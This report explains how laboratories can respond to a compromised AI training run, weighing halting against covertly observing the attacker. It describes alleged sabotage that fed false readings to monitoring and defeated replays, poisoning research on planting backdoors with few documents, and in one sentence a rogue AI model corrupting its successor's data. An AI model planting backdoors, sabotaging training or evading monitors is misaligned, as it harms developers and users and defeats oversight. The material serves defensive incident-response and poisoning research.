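# Halting a Compromised Training Run or Watching the Attacker

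## Training pipelines, how they are compromised, and the two responses

Developers produce a large AI model in a training run, which often lasts weeks on thousands of chips. The training pipeline consists of the data, the code, the machines and the operators' accounts. An attacker inside the pipeline can change what the model learns, ruin the model or steal it. A developer who finds signs of an attacker has two broad choices: stop the run at once, or quietly watch for a while to learn who the attacker is and how far they have got. Security teams have argued over the same choice for ordinary computers since at least 1991. Very little published advice deals with training runs in particular, so laboratories have to borrow advice on ordinary intrusions, which doesn't fully apply.

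Suppose an engineer checks the training data against its recorded hashes in the third week of a run and finds that several hundred files no longer match. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one letter of the file changes the string. The model has already trained on some of the changed files and will reach the rest next week. Nobody on the team remembers editing them. The mismatch proves only that the files have changed since someone recorded the hashes. A colleague may have cleaned the data again and forgotten to update the record, or a disk may have failed. But if an intruder changed the files, that person may still be in the system and able to see what the team does next. Stopping the run would alert the intruder, and asking around might too.

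### Where an attacker can get in

The pipeline starts with collecting data for pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. The sources include web crawls, code repositories, books, forums and text written by other models, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). Nobody can check that much material by hand. Engineers then remove duplicates, filter for quality and split the text into tokens, the short units that a model reads. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) counts both this preparation and training itself among the points where an attacker can interfere. The training code feeds the prepared data to the model in batches and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. At intervals, the code saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the training state from which engineers can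 resume. Finally, engineers fine-tune the model on smaller, more targeted datasets.

Public data is the easiest way to compromise a training run because it requires no break-in. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recount how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used in training its R1 model. Users could then get round the model's safety guardrails. An attacker using this route cannot reliably target a particular run, because they do not control whether their text survives filtering or reaches the run at all. However, the malicious text usually enters the data before anyone computes a hash, so checking the files against their recorded hashes does not reveal it. The attacker may also have no foothold (an account, program or machine through which to return), in which case the responder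 has nobody to watch or remove.

Training code also depends on other people's software. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of attacks on systems that use language models, covers tampering with third-party components and the more familiar theft of developers' credentials by phishing or malware. Those credentials may give the attacker access to both the training data and the code repositories. At the end of the pipeline, an attacker can replace a finished checkpoint with a doctored one, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to sign checkpoints and verify where each one came from.

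If someone altered the engineer's files on purpose, the mismatch rules out an outsider who only planted text on the web. A person or program with permission to write to the company's storage made the change, which points to a bad software component, a stolen account or an insider.

An insider has legitimate access and often knows what the monitoring misses. Banerjee and Aarne note that most fine-tuning data is private, so poisoning it generally requires inside access, and that an insider can study the company's data filters and write examples that pass them. They rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, but the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. An insider could also be an AI model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes the possibility that a rogue model working inside a laboratory corrupts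 the data or code for its successor.

The most detailed public allegations about an insider concern an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Fortune (2024) reported that the company confirmed firing the intern, who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with model training. Former colleagues published a long technical account in October 2026, which 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) retells for Chinese business readers. They allege that the intern secretly changed code and data for nearly five months in 2024, first in a research project on fewer than a hundred processors and then in a flagship video model on several hundred. The intern admits to shutting down a fellow intern's jobs about five times over ten days but denies any deeper tampering. A court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan of the 8 million it had claimed, and the appeal is still open.

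The colleagues making the accusations have an interest in the outcome, and the intern has not publicly answered their latest material. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) partly confirmed the colleagues' identities, finding that two of the three named witnesses were joint first authors on the video project.

### Backdoors, sabotage and theft

How much harm a delay does depends largely on what the attacker wants. Poisoning means altering the training data, or the process that uses it, so that the model learns something the attacker chose. The most worrying result today is a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A backdoored coding model might write sound software for everyone except one government agency. Banerjee and Aarne class backdoors as "subversion", together with steady political bias and "secret loyalties", in which a future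 model would scheme for the attacker without needing a trigger. Testers can find political bias by asking enough political questions, but a backdoor can stay dormant through every test the developer runs. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one.

Sabotage is a less ambitious attack, meant only to make the model worse or prevent it from being completed. Banerjee and Aarne consider it relatively easy to detect, because a weaker model does worse on benchmarks. The ByteDance allegations are a reason for caution. By the colleagues' account, altered code sent normal readings to the monitoring dashboards while the model deteriorated, and engineers spent more than two months looking for faults in the network and the numerical software. The colleagues describe bugs planted in training infrastructure, which Banerjee and Aarne leave outside their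 scope. Their optimism about detection may therefore be justified for a finished model but not for a run in progress.

An attacker who wants to steal the weights, the data or the company's methods has good reason not to damage the model. Halting the run does little to prevent theft, because stored checkpoints are as easy to copy as before. A responder who finds altered data also can't rule out theft. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US programme on hidden triggers in AI models, describes how an intruder with one foothold in an AI provider's systems could reach the weights, tamper with datasets or insert triggers.

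Plain destruction, by contrast, presents hardly any dilemma, because watching can help only while an attacker still has something left to do. OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) records the case of a Beijing engineer who wiped models and training data to free server space for personal use. The damage was complete when the files were gone. The court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months, according to 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026).

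### Halting, quarantining and evicting are separate actions

"Shut it down" may mean any of three things during an incident. Halting stops the training run. Quarantine bars a model, checkpoint or dataset from any use until someone clears it. Eviction removes all of the attacker's access in one coordinated operation. A team can do any one of these without the other two, and confusing them leads to serious mistakes.

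If the account by ByteDance's engineers is right, their video model's training run kept failing from May to July 2024, at first every two or three days and eventually within two or three hours of each restart. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to bring it back. Each failure stopped the run as completely as a deliberate halt would have, but none evicted the attacker or removed the cause. Meanwhile, the intern attended the daily troubleshooting meetings and belonged to the core debugging chat, which the colleagues believe allowed the intern to follow the search and adjust the code to stay ahead of it.

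A halt also doesn't stop people from using earlier checkpoints. Researchers may be testing last week's checkpoint, or using it to generate training data for another model, and any backdoor in it would spread with it. Quarantine prevents such use and does not require a halt. A company can let the run continue solely as a decoy, so that the attacker notices nothing, while making sure that no one uses the result.

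Eviction cleans the machines and accounts but leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the model has already trained on the altered files, whatever it learned from them remains after the attacker loses access. If the engineer finds that all the altered files were still waiting in the queue, the company might reasonably evict the attacker, restore the files from a clean copy and let the run continue. To know which case applies, the company needs to know the scope of compromise, meaning all the accounts, machines, data and checkpoints that the attacker has touched. Watching the attacker is one way to find that out.

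### "Protect and Proceed" or "Pursue and Prosecute"

The two responses got their names in the *Site Security Handbook* (Holbrook and Reynolds, 1991), published as RFC 1244 in the Request for Comments series of technical memos. The handbook advised system administrators and decision makers at sites with computers on the internet. Its opening scenarios include the question of whether to leave a system open to monitor an intruder or close the holes at once.

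Under "Protect and Proceed" the site interferes with the intruder, blocks further access, assesses the damage and gets its users back to normal as fast as it can, shutting facilities down if necessary. The weakness of this course, as Holbrook and Reynolds saw it, is that an unidentified intruder may come back by another path or attack someone else. "Pursue and Prosecute" lets the intruder carry on until the site can identify the people responsible. Police and prosecutors favoured it, but they could not shield the site from lawsuits by users whose data suffered in the meantime. The handbook lists six conditions that favour protecting and fourteen that favour pursuing, which come down to these:

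| Consideration | Favours Protect and Proceed | Favours Pursue and Prosecute |
|---|---|---|
| State of the assets | Poorly protected | Well protected, with good backups |
| Cost of further access | Potentially a great financial loss | A loss the site will accept, or one smaller than the disruption from present and future break-ins |
| Pattern of attack | No condition listed | Frequent and intense, or a site that regularly attracts intruders |
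| Control over the intruder | No condition listed | Staff can limit the intruder's access and have the tools and skill to monitor it |
| Prosecution | Impossible or unwanted | Management wants it, staff know what evidence it takes, and the site has police contacts and someone versed in the law |
| Users | Unknown, or inexperienced with vulnerable work, or likely to sue | The site is ready for their legal claims |

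Much of this carries over to a training run. The item about backups needs the most care, because every checkpoint saved after the first altered batch may carry the attack. A laboratory that saves a checkpoint every few hours may therefore have fewer clean backups than it appears to. Holbrook and Reynolds observed a similar problem at many sites, which kept reinfecting themselves with viruses because nobody had cleaned the backups.

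The benefit of watching an intruder has also changed since 1991, when the aim of pursuit was to identify the intruder and, with luck, secure a conviction. None of the fourteen conditions concerns learning which files and machines the intruder has reached. That knowledge may be more useful than an arrest to a laboratory trying to work out which checkpoint it can safely go back to.

Elsewhere, the handbook calls the decision "trivial" when proprietary information is at risk, and advises shutting the system down. A frontier model's weights are highly proprietary, but halting a training job does less to protect them than that advice assumes. Shutting down a computer in 1991 also cut off the intruder, whereas halting a training job leaves the attacker's accounts working and the weights in storage. The advice therefore supports fast eviction more than it supports halting the job. Eviction still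 has a drawback, because removing all access "will obviously notify all users, including the alleged problem users".

### From the 1997 handbook to current NIST guidance

*Site Security Handbook* (Fraser, 1997), which replaced the earlier handbook, dropped the names for the two responses but still presented the choice between them. Fraser was less favorable to watching, and allowed that a site might not think seeing the hacker's activity was worth the risk of continued access. In a remark that closely fits training runs, Fraser also warned that without procedures agreed in advance, the person in charge often lacks the authority for hard decisions such as losing "the results of a costly experiment by shutting down a system".

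The standard reference in the United States became SP 800-61, the incident-handling guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Revision 2, published in August 2012, came close to prohibiting organisations from quietly watching an attacker. It allowed them to redirect the attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment for monitoring activity and gathering evidence, if their legal department agreed. It told responders to use no other method of monitoring, partly because an organisation that knowingly leaves a compromised system running may be liable for attacks launched from it. It called delayed containment, meaning any delay in stopping an attacker from doing more harm, "dangerous because an attacker could escalate unauthorized access or compromise other systems".

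The same section also includes a less often remembered caution that containment can itself cause damage. A hidden process that regularly contacts another machine may wipe the disk when someone cuts the connection. Revision 2 therefore supports the view that leaving a known intruder loose on real systems is a bad option, but not the view that immediate containment is always safe.

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues published revision 3 of the guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, in April 2025. They replaced most of the detailed instructions with short recommendations because, they explained, the details went out of date too fast for a fixed document. Under item RS.MA-03, responders should choose a strategy by balancing quick recovery against "the need to observe the attacker or conduct a more thorough investigation", so observation is now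 a legitimate aim alongside recovery. The revision keeps the sandbox passage and the advice to consult lawyers first, but it softens the warning to say that the delay "can be dangerous" and drops the instruction to use no other method of monitoring.

Revision 3 leaves each organisation to balance stopping an attacker against watching one. Nelson and colleagues suggest factors for ranking incidents, such as how critical the asset is, how far the attack has progressed, what is known about the attacker and how recoverable the damage is. They do not weight these factors or limit how long a team may watch. They also dropped the old prohibition without saying when, if ever, a team may observe an attacker on live systems instead of in a sandbox. This omission matters for training because a convincing sandbox for a run on thousands of chips would itself need a great many chips.

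Their idea of recovery also fits a training run poorly. They tell responders to check backups for signs of compromise and corruption, then restore from clean ones. These checks are well understood for ordinary files, but a checkpoint can pass all of them, with its hash intact and its format valid, and still contain a backdoor that the model learned before anyone noticed the altered data.

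## The first hours: confirming the compromise and keeping the evidence

Whether the company later halts the run or watches the intruder, responders must first find out whether an attack took place, save records that will soon vanish, avoid alerting the intruder and look for other footholds. These jobs overlap. Fraser advised taking a snapshot of the system as soon as anyone suspects trouble, but warned that most apparent break-ins are "simply anomalies such as hardware failures". Responders therefore start copying before they know whether there is an attacker, and most of the copies will turn out to be unnecessary.

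### Telling an attack from a fault

Crashes and code changes often interrupt large training runs, so a crash or an unfamiliar code change is very weak evidence of a compromise. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs in three months. Engineers caused 9,582 of these by stopping a job to change its code or data. One job on 1,000 chips started 28 times in ten days.

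Altered data files are easier to judge. The engineer whose files no longer match their hashes can copy them and recompute the hashes on a second machine, in case the first one misread the disk, then compare an altered file with a backup. A failing disk tends to leave truncated files or stretches of garbage, whereas a person leaves readable text with particular sentences changed. A forgotten cleaning job also leaves readable text, but it should appear in the job scheduler's records, and it usually changes every file that meets some rule. If the edits are readable, confined to a few hundred files and unexplained by any job, few innocent explanations remain.

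The team can check the code by comparing what is on the machines with what it approved. Wan and colleagues' system stores every code change in a database, which makes the comparison easy. The comparison has to cover installed libraries as well as the laboratory's own repository, because a review of the team's own code would miss a change to a library. In the ByteDance case, 虎嗅网 reports that former colleagues allege the intern edited the source of PyTorch, the library that the training code runs on.

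Odd account activity is harder to interpret. A login at three in the morning from a new address may belong to an engineer who is travelling or who has just been paged to fix a crashed run. Asking the engineer is risky, because they may be the attacker, or the attacker may be reading their messages. On-call rotas, travel bookings and building-access records can often settle the question without contacting the engineer.

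People outside security first notice a jump in the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the training of a 300-billion-parameter model, attributes such spikes mostly to interactions between particular data and the state of the optimizer. The optimizer is the part of the training code that decides how far to move each weight, partly from a running record of earlier adjustments. Faulty chips can also cause spikes through silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a training run in which the system repeated about 0.25% of steps because of suspected corruption. Only 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware fault.

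A smooth loss curve does not rule out a compromise. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared identical models trained on healthy machines and on fifteen that had failed factory-style stress tests. In pretraining, the loss stayed similar while the weights drifted apart. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) also found that the loss often looked normal while faults changed the model's later behaviour. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found brief spikes and lasting changes to the weights. Sabotage can go unnoticed in the same way, as it allegedly did at ByteDance.

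The better test is to replay the suspicious steps. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance team that started ten runs from one checkpoint. The loss spiked at different steps in some runs and stayed normal in others. The engineers inferred a hardware fault, because a software bug would normally appear at the same step each time. They eventually confirmed that a chip was defective.

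An attacker can imitate that pattern. According to the former colleagues, as retold by 虎嗅网, the intern made machines skip a synchronisation step with very low probability and replaced the fixed seed for shuffling the data with the current time. A seed is the starting number from which a program generates its "random" choices, so the same seed gives the same order. With a new order on every attempt, engineers could not reproduce a failure, and anyone reasoning as Zheng's team did would have blamed the hardware.

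A replay that can expose tampering therefore needs more control. The team loads a saved checkpoint, fixes the seeds, serves the recorded data in its recorded order and runs code that it has rebuilt from reviewed source. It then changes one thing at a time:

- If the fault follows a particular machine, the hardware is probably to blame.
- If it follows a particular file, the team should look at the data.
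- If it appears only with the code from the live cluster, someone has changed that code, though perhaps by mistake.

Comparing machines with one another is not enough, because altered code that they all share will give the same wrong answer everywhere.

Zheng and colleagues found that making training repeatable had no measurable effect on its speed and cut debugging time by 70%. But standard stress tests missed more than 60% of their defective chips, so a clean hardware test is weak evidence of sabotage. Using ordinary reruns to find a chip that errs in one replay out of ten thousand would take about three times as much computation as the whole training run. A responder will sometimes have to act without knowing what caused a loss spike. Readable edits, together with a write that nobody can explain, are much stronger grounds for declaring a compromise than anything in the loss curve.

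### Saving what will vanish

The laboratory's own recovery software may destroy more evidence than the intruder does. Wan and colleagues designed their recovery software to isolate faults quickly, even if the exact cause remains unknown. When a job fails without an obvious cause, the software tests the machines, restarts the job, rolls back recent code and only then tries a replay. Across 19 large jobs, a plain restart resolved 22.7% of failures. This approach is sensible, but every restart wipes memory, and a rollback can remove the altered code before anyone has looked at it. The team therefore needs to make its copies before the recovery software acts.

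Frequent hardware failures give the team some cover. Google had several hardware interruptions an hour, and at that scale a machine leaving a job for "repair" is unlikely to raise suspicion.

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) sets out the usual order for collecting evidence from ordinary computers, starting with whatever disappears fastest: memory, then temporary files, then disks, and archives last. It advises investigators to collect before analysing and to leave the machine running until collection is finished. They should bring their own tools on read-only media, because an intruder may have altered the programs on the machine. Like NIST, it warns that cutting the network connection may trigger a wipe.

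Applied to a training run, the order comes out roughly like this:

| Evidence | What destroys it | What it can later establish |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the machines and chips | A restart, or the end of the job | Which code was really running, including code that never touched a disk, and which connections were open |
| Checkpoints in memory or on local disks | Newer checkpoints | The state of the model closest to the tampering |
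| Login, storage and scheduler logs | Retention limits, or an intruder with administrator rights | Which account wrote a file, from where and when |
| Stored checkpoints with optimizer state | Automatic clean-up | Whether the recorded data and code really produce the recorded weights |
| The order in which the job served its data | Many jobs never record it | Which checkpoints predate the first altered file |
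| Random seeds | A restart that picks new ones | Whether a replay differs by chance or because something changed |
| Library versions and machine images | Routine upgrades | Whether bad code came from its publisher or from someone on site |

The optimizer state is easy to overlook because the model works without it, but the run can't be resumed exactly without the information it holds from earlier steps. With complete checkpoints from before and after the first file was altered, an investigator can repeat the steps between them. If the repeat yields the same weights, the recorded data and code account for the result. Otherwise, something outside the records affected the run, whether a faulty chip or a person.

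Checkpoints can take up terabytes each, so a laboratory can't keep them all. The most important ones to keep are those just before and after the first known alteration, plus a few from earlier weeks in case the tampering began sooner. Copying them to separate storage is less conspicuous than changing a deletion setting that every engineer can see.

The record of data order has to show what the model actually received, which may differ from the plan. For example, the training system in *Every FLOP Counts* skips an update when the loss spikes and randomly puts the same data back into later batches. An investigator with only the original schedule could be wrong about which week the model trained on an altered file, and so judge a checkpoint clean when it had already learned from that file.

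Dates on files are weak evidence. 虎嗅网 reports that the scripts former colleagues say they recovered from the intern's directory included one for defeating timestamp audits. A log on a separate storage server that the suspect can't reach is better evidence of when a file changed. Brezinski and Killalea also tell investigators to record how far each machine's clock has drifted. An error of a few minutes can make a file appear to have changed before the person who changed it logged in.

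Opening the evidence is risky because some file formats can carry code that runs when somebody loads the file. People Matters, a trade publication, reports that ByteDance's investigation found the intern had planted a backdoor in checkpoint files that used an unsafe format. Investigators should work on a copy, on a machine with no connection to the cluster.

All of this evidence may end up in court. Brezinski and Killalea recommend computing a checksum for each item, signing it and recording everyone who has held it. They warn that investigators may have to testify years later. Nelson and colleagues accept that many incidents don't justify such formality, but an employee's suspected sabotage of an expensive training run probably does.

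### Keeping the intruder unaware

*Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020) contains the best-known list of early mistakes. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote the advisory with its counterparts in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, where it is numbered AA20-245A. Its central advice is to collect artefacts, logs and data first, then fix the problem without revealing that it has been found.

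A conscientious administrator would make several of the mistakes by instinct. Resetting one stolen password is a mistake because the intruder probably has others and can create more. Blocking the intruder's server achieves little because a replacement is cheap, and the defenders can no longer see the traffic afterwards. Even pinging that server or looking up its address can reveal the investigation. The advisory also warns against discussing the incident on the network under investigation, cleaning machines before saving their data, and removing a symptom without learning how it got there. The five agencies explain their reasons but give no figures on how often such errors alert an intruder, so the list reflects experienced judgement.

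CISA (2020), the American partner, has archived its announcement of the advisory with other material that may be out of date. The 2020 advisory is still more useful for the first day than the NIST guide of April 2025, which is much less detailed. However, the advisory's examples lean towards office networks and Windows, and a training cluster usually runs Linux.

Restoring the altered files from backup straight away would be a training team's instinctive mistake. It overwrites the evidence, and an intruder who checks the files will see that the edits are gone. Posting "has anyone touched these shards?" in the engineering channel is just as bad, because it can alert an intruder who reads the channel. (Shards are the files into which engineers split a dataset.) Automatic alerts can also tip off the intruder. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider having alerts open tickets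 automatically, but they also want incident records restricted to authorised staff. A hash alarm that opens a ticket the whole team can read goes against the second recommendation.

Only a few people should know, and they should talk by phone or through accounts and devices that the company's administrators don't control. The group might be a security lead, one engineer who understands the run, someone who can read the storage logs, a lawyer and an executive with authority to stop training. The ByteDance intern allegedly sat in on the troubleshooting meetings, so nobody whose account appears in the suspicious records should join until other evidence clears them.

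A small group may leave out the person who could quickly explain the changed files. Fraser preferred to decide as a group whether an incident was real, and warned that false or incomplete information can make matters worse. A reasonable middle course is to keep the group small but tell its members everything, and to bring in another person as soon as the group needs their knowledge to answer a specific question. In the engineer's case, the remaining altered files will not reach the model until next week, so keeping quiet for a day adds little poisoned data to the training run. The group would have far less time if the files were due that evening.

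### Hunting for further footholds

Threat hunting means looking for an intruder who has not set off an alarm. The hunter forms a hypothesis about what the attacker would have done, works out what traces that would have left, and checks the records for them. A cluster of thousands of machines produces too many logs to read without a hypothesis to narrow the search. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to search likely targets as well as known ones, because a superficial search can let an attack "continue indefinitely on other targets".

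The engineer's altered files can serve as an example. The details below are invented, but they rely on records that a well-run cluster would keep. The hunters work from copies of the logs on a separate machine because an intruder with administrator rights might notice searches on the live system.

The investigation begins with one altered shard. The team recorded its hash on 2 March, and the shard failed a hash check on 24 March. The storage log contains one write to it between those dates, at 02:14 on 11 March, from the service account of a program that cleans data every week. The scheduler has no cleaning job for that night, which is evidence against a routine run.

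The next hypothesis is that somebody logged in by hand under the program's account. The login records confirm this, showing a session opened at 02:09 with an SSH key, a file that takes the place of a password. Someone had added the key three days earlier from an engineer's personal account, connecting from an address the engineer had never used. The engineer may have added it, or a thief may have had the engineer's password, but attribution can wait.

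The hunters now follow two accounts instead of one file. They list everything either account did from several weeks before 8 March onwards. The list includes writes to 340 shards. They compare these with the record of data order and find that the model has already trained on 212 of them, starting on 13 March. They also find downloads of two checkpoints, which raise the possibility of theft, and an edit to the shared data-loading library that is missing from the code repository. Because of the edit, they widen the search to every other job that loaded the library, including another team's fine-tuning run.

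An intruder this careful would expect to lose the SSH key eventually and would probably have left another way back in. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists places to look on Linux machines, including scheduled tasks, additional SSH keys and system accounts that can suddenly accept a login. It also recommends frequency analysis, which means establishing what is normal and examining whatever differs. This should work unusually well on a training cluster, because the machines are supposed to be identical. Wan and colleagues use the same idea to find faults. Their software groups machines by what their processes are doing, then treats the largest groups as healthy and the rest as suspect.

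Suppose 1,023 machines have the same scheduled tasks and one has an extra task that contacts an outside address every night. The hunters copy the extra task but leave it and the address alone for now. They also compare the shared tasks with the original machine image, because an intruder who altered the image would have put the same foothold on every machine.

The hunters repeat the process for each new account or machine they find, until a full round turns up nothing new. Even then, they can vouch only for the period their logs cover. If the login records for February are missing, they have to treat February as unknown. ByteDance's internal notice dated the intern's interference to June and July 2024. If the former colleagues are right that it began in March, the notice left out the first three months.

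## What continued training costs, and what it takes to trust the model again

If the engineer's company quarantines every checkpoint on the day it finds the altered files, the poisoned model can't reach users, and the direct harm from further training is wasted computing and delay. A run using 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each would waste $20,000 an hour, or $480,000 a day, and each day would also push back the model's release by a day.

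Halting the run saves this money only if the chips can then do work that somebody trusts. They can't while the intruder still has access to the cluster, because a new run would be open to the same tampering. Until the company evicts the intruder, it loses about $480,000 a day whether the run continues or the chips sit idle. Its total loss therefore depends much more on when it evicts the intruder than on when it halts the run. The exception is a company with a second, clean cluster, which can restart there as soon as it has a checkpoint it trusts.

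### Losses that quarantine doesn't contain

Quarantine may come too late. In the engineer's case, the model first trained on an altered file on 13 March and the hash check failed on 24 March, so for eleven days other teams could take checkpoints that nobody suspected. One team may have started fine-tuning its own model from such a checkpoint, and another may have used one to write training data for a different model.

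Data written by a poisoned model is hard to screen because it can look harmless. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained "student" models on text that "teacher" models had written and that was unrelated in meaning to the trait under study. Backdoors and a tendency to hack in a chess environment still passed from teacher to student. The student hacked in 58.3% of chess episodes, against 10.9% for the same model without the extra training. The amount of transfer varied considerably with the set-up. Earlier work, summarised in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), found that this kind of transfer requires teacher and student to share the same starting weights. That requirement is a weaker safeguard inside a laboratory than outside, because a company's models often derive from the same earlier model.

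The company therefore has to trace what its checkpoints produced as well as where they went. Reading the generated data for anything suspicious won't be enough. It is safer to quarantine every dataset that any checkpoint from 13 March or later helped generate, and every model trained on those datasets.

Unlike poisoning, theft causes an immediate and permanent loss. A connection that carries a gigabyte a second can transfer a two-terabyte checkpoint in about 33 minutes, and the company can't get the copy back. A poisoned model can always be deleted and replaced, so the loss is at most the cost of a complete retraining as long as the quarantine holds. The loss from stolen weights has no such limit, nor does the loss from stolen credentials, which may give access to systems unrelated to training.

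The intruder in the engineer's case has already downloaded two checkpoints, and the company can't undo that. But later checkpoints will be better models, and the intruder could still steal those. An intruder's access to the weights is a strong reason to evict them quickly, while poison in a quarantined run is a fairly weak one.

### How much poison is enough

Whether another day of poisoned training makes the model worse depends partly on how much poisoned data it has already trained on. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question, and came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), with proportionally more text for larger models. They scattered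 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, each of which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

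If this pattern holds for a live run, damage builds up unevenly. A model trained on fifty of the attacker's documents may have learned nothing the attacker can use. After several hundred it may have the whole backdoor, and the next thousand add little. The engineer's model has trained on 212 altered shards, each of which could hold thousands of documents, so halting before it reaches the remaining 128 may achieve nothing. If someone had noticed on the morning of 13 March, an immediate halt might have kept the backdoor out.

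The figure of 250, though, applies to one crude behaviour and is not a safe limit or even a typical one. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more dangerous behaviour, in which a model working as an agent runs a command of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoned 0.1% of that text (roughly half a million documents), and kept all later training clean. They gave each finished agent 32 attempts at every test prompt. The largest agent produced the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of file path that turns up in ordinary requests, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string.

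In a single series of runs with the rare trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4% when Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500. That is still ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a fine-tuning attack that doesn't fit the constant-number rule. Its success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, and 2,000 of them among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. A responder who knows how many altered documents the model has seen, but not what they were meant to do, therefore can't estimate the damage from that count alone.

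Larger models appear to be easier to poison. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the success rate of the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* also found larger models significantly more susceptible, across 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are orders of magnitude bigger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to check. Because they used a fixed command, it also remains an open question whether an attacker could plant something subtler just as firmly, such as a habit of leaving a different security hole in each program the model edits.

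### Whether later training removes a backdoor

If the company evicts the intruder, restores the altered files and lets the run continue, several weeks of clean training might gradually remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested something close to this on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point, taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They had only three such cases and declined to generalize from them.

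Briefly training a model on clean data may not weaken its backdoors. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained control copies on clean text for 20 steps, the backdoors remained intact.

The training that turns a raw model into an assistant or agent has had very mixed effects on planted attacks. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found that three of four attacks planted in pretraining measurably survived it. In Hu and colleagues' work, the 4-billion-parameter agent's 92% success rate hardly changed during training on human preferences and then reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

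Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started instead with finished coding models and planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning then cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model, but reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, in which clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The experiments differ in model, trigger and dose, and nobody yet knows which of these determines whether a backdoor survives. A company therefore can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor, and even a 7% success rate is useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

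Hu and colleagues also found that their backdoors rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Fine-tuning on clean examples taught them the format, and the backdoors appeared. A checkpoint from the middle of a run could therefore pass a backdoor test even if the tester knew the trigger. Ordinary benchmarks won't help either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

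Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. Clarke and colleagues had a model compose 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and each was a reply to a prompt from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the extra steps don't explain the result.

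Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists the task and the name always occur together, and the model links German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without Michael or the influence of German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They put this into a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 0.76, near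 the measured 72%.

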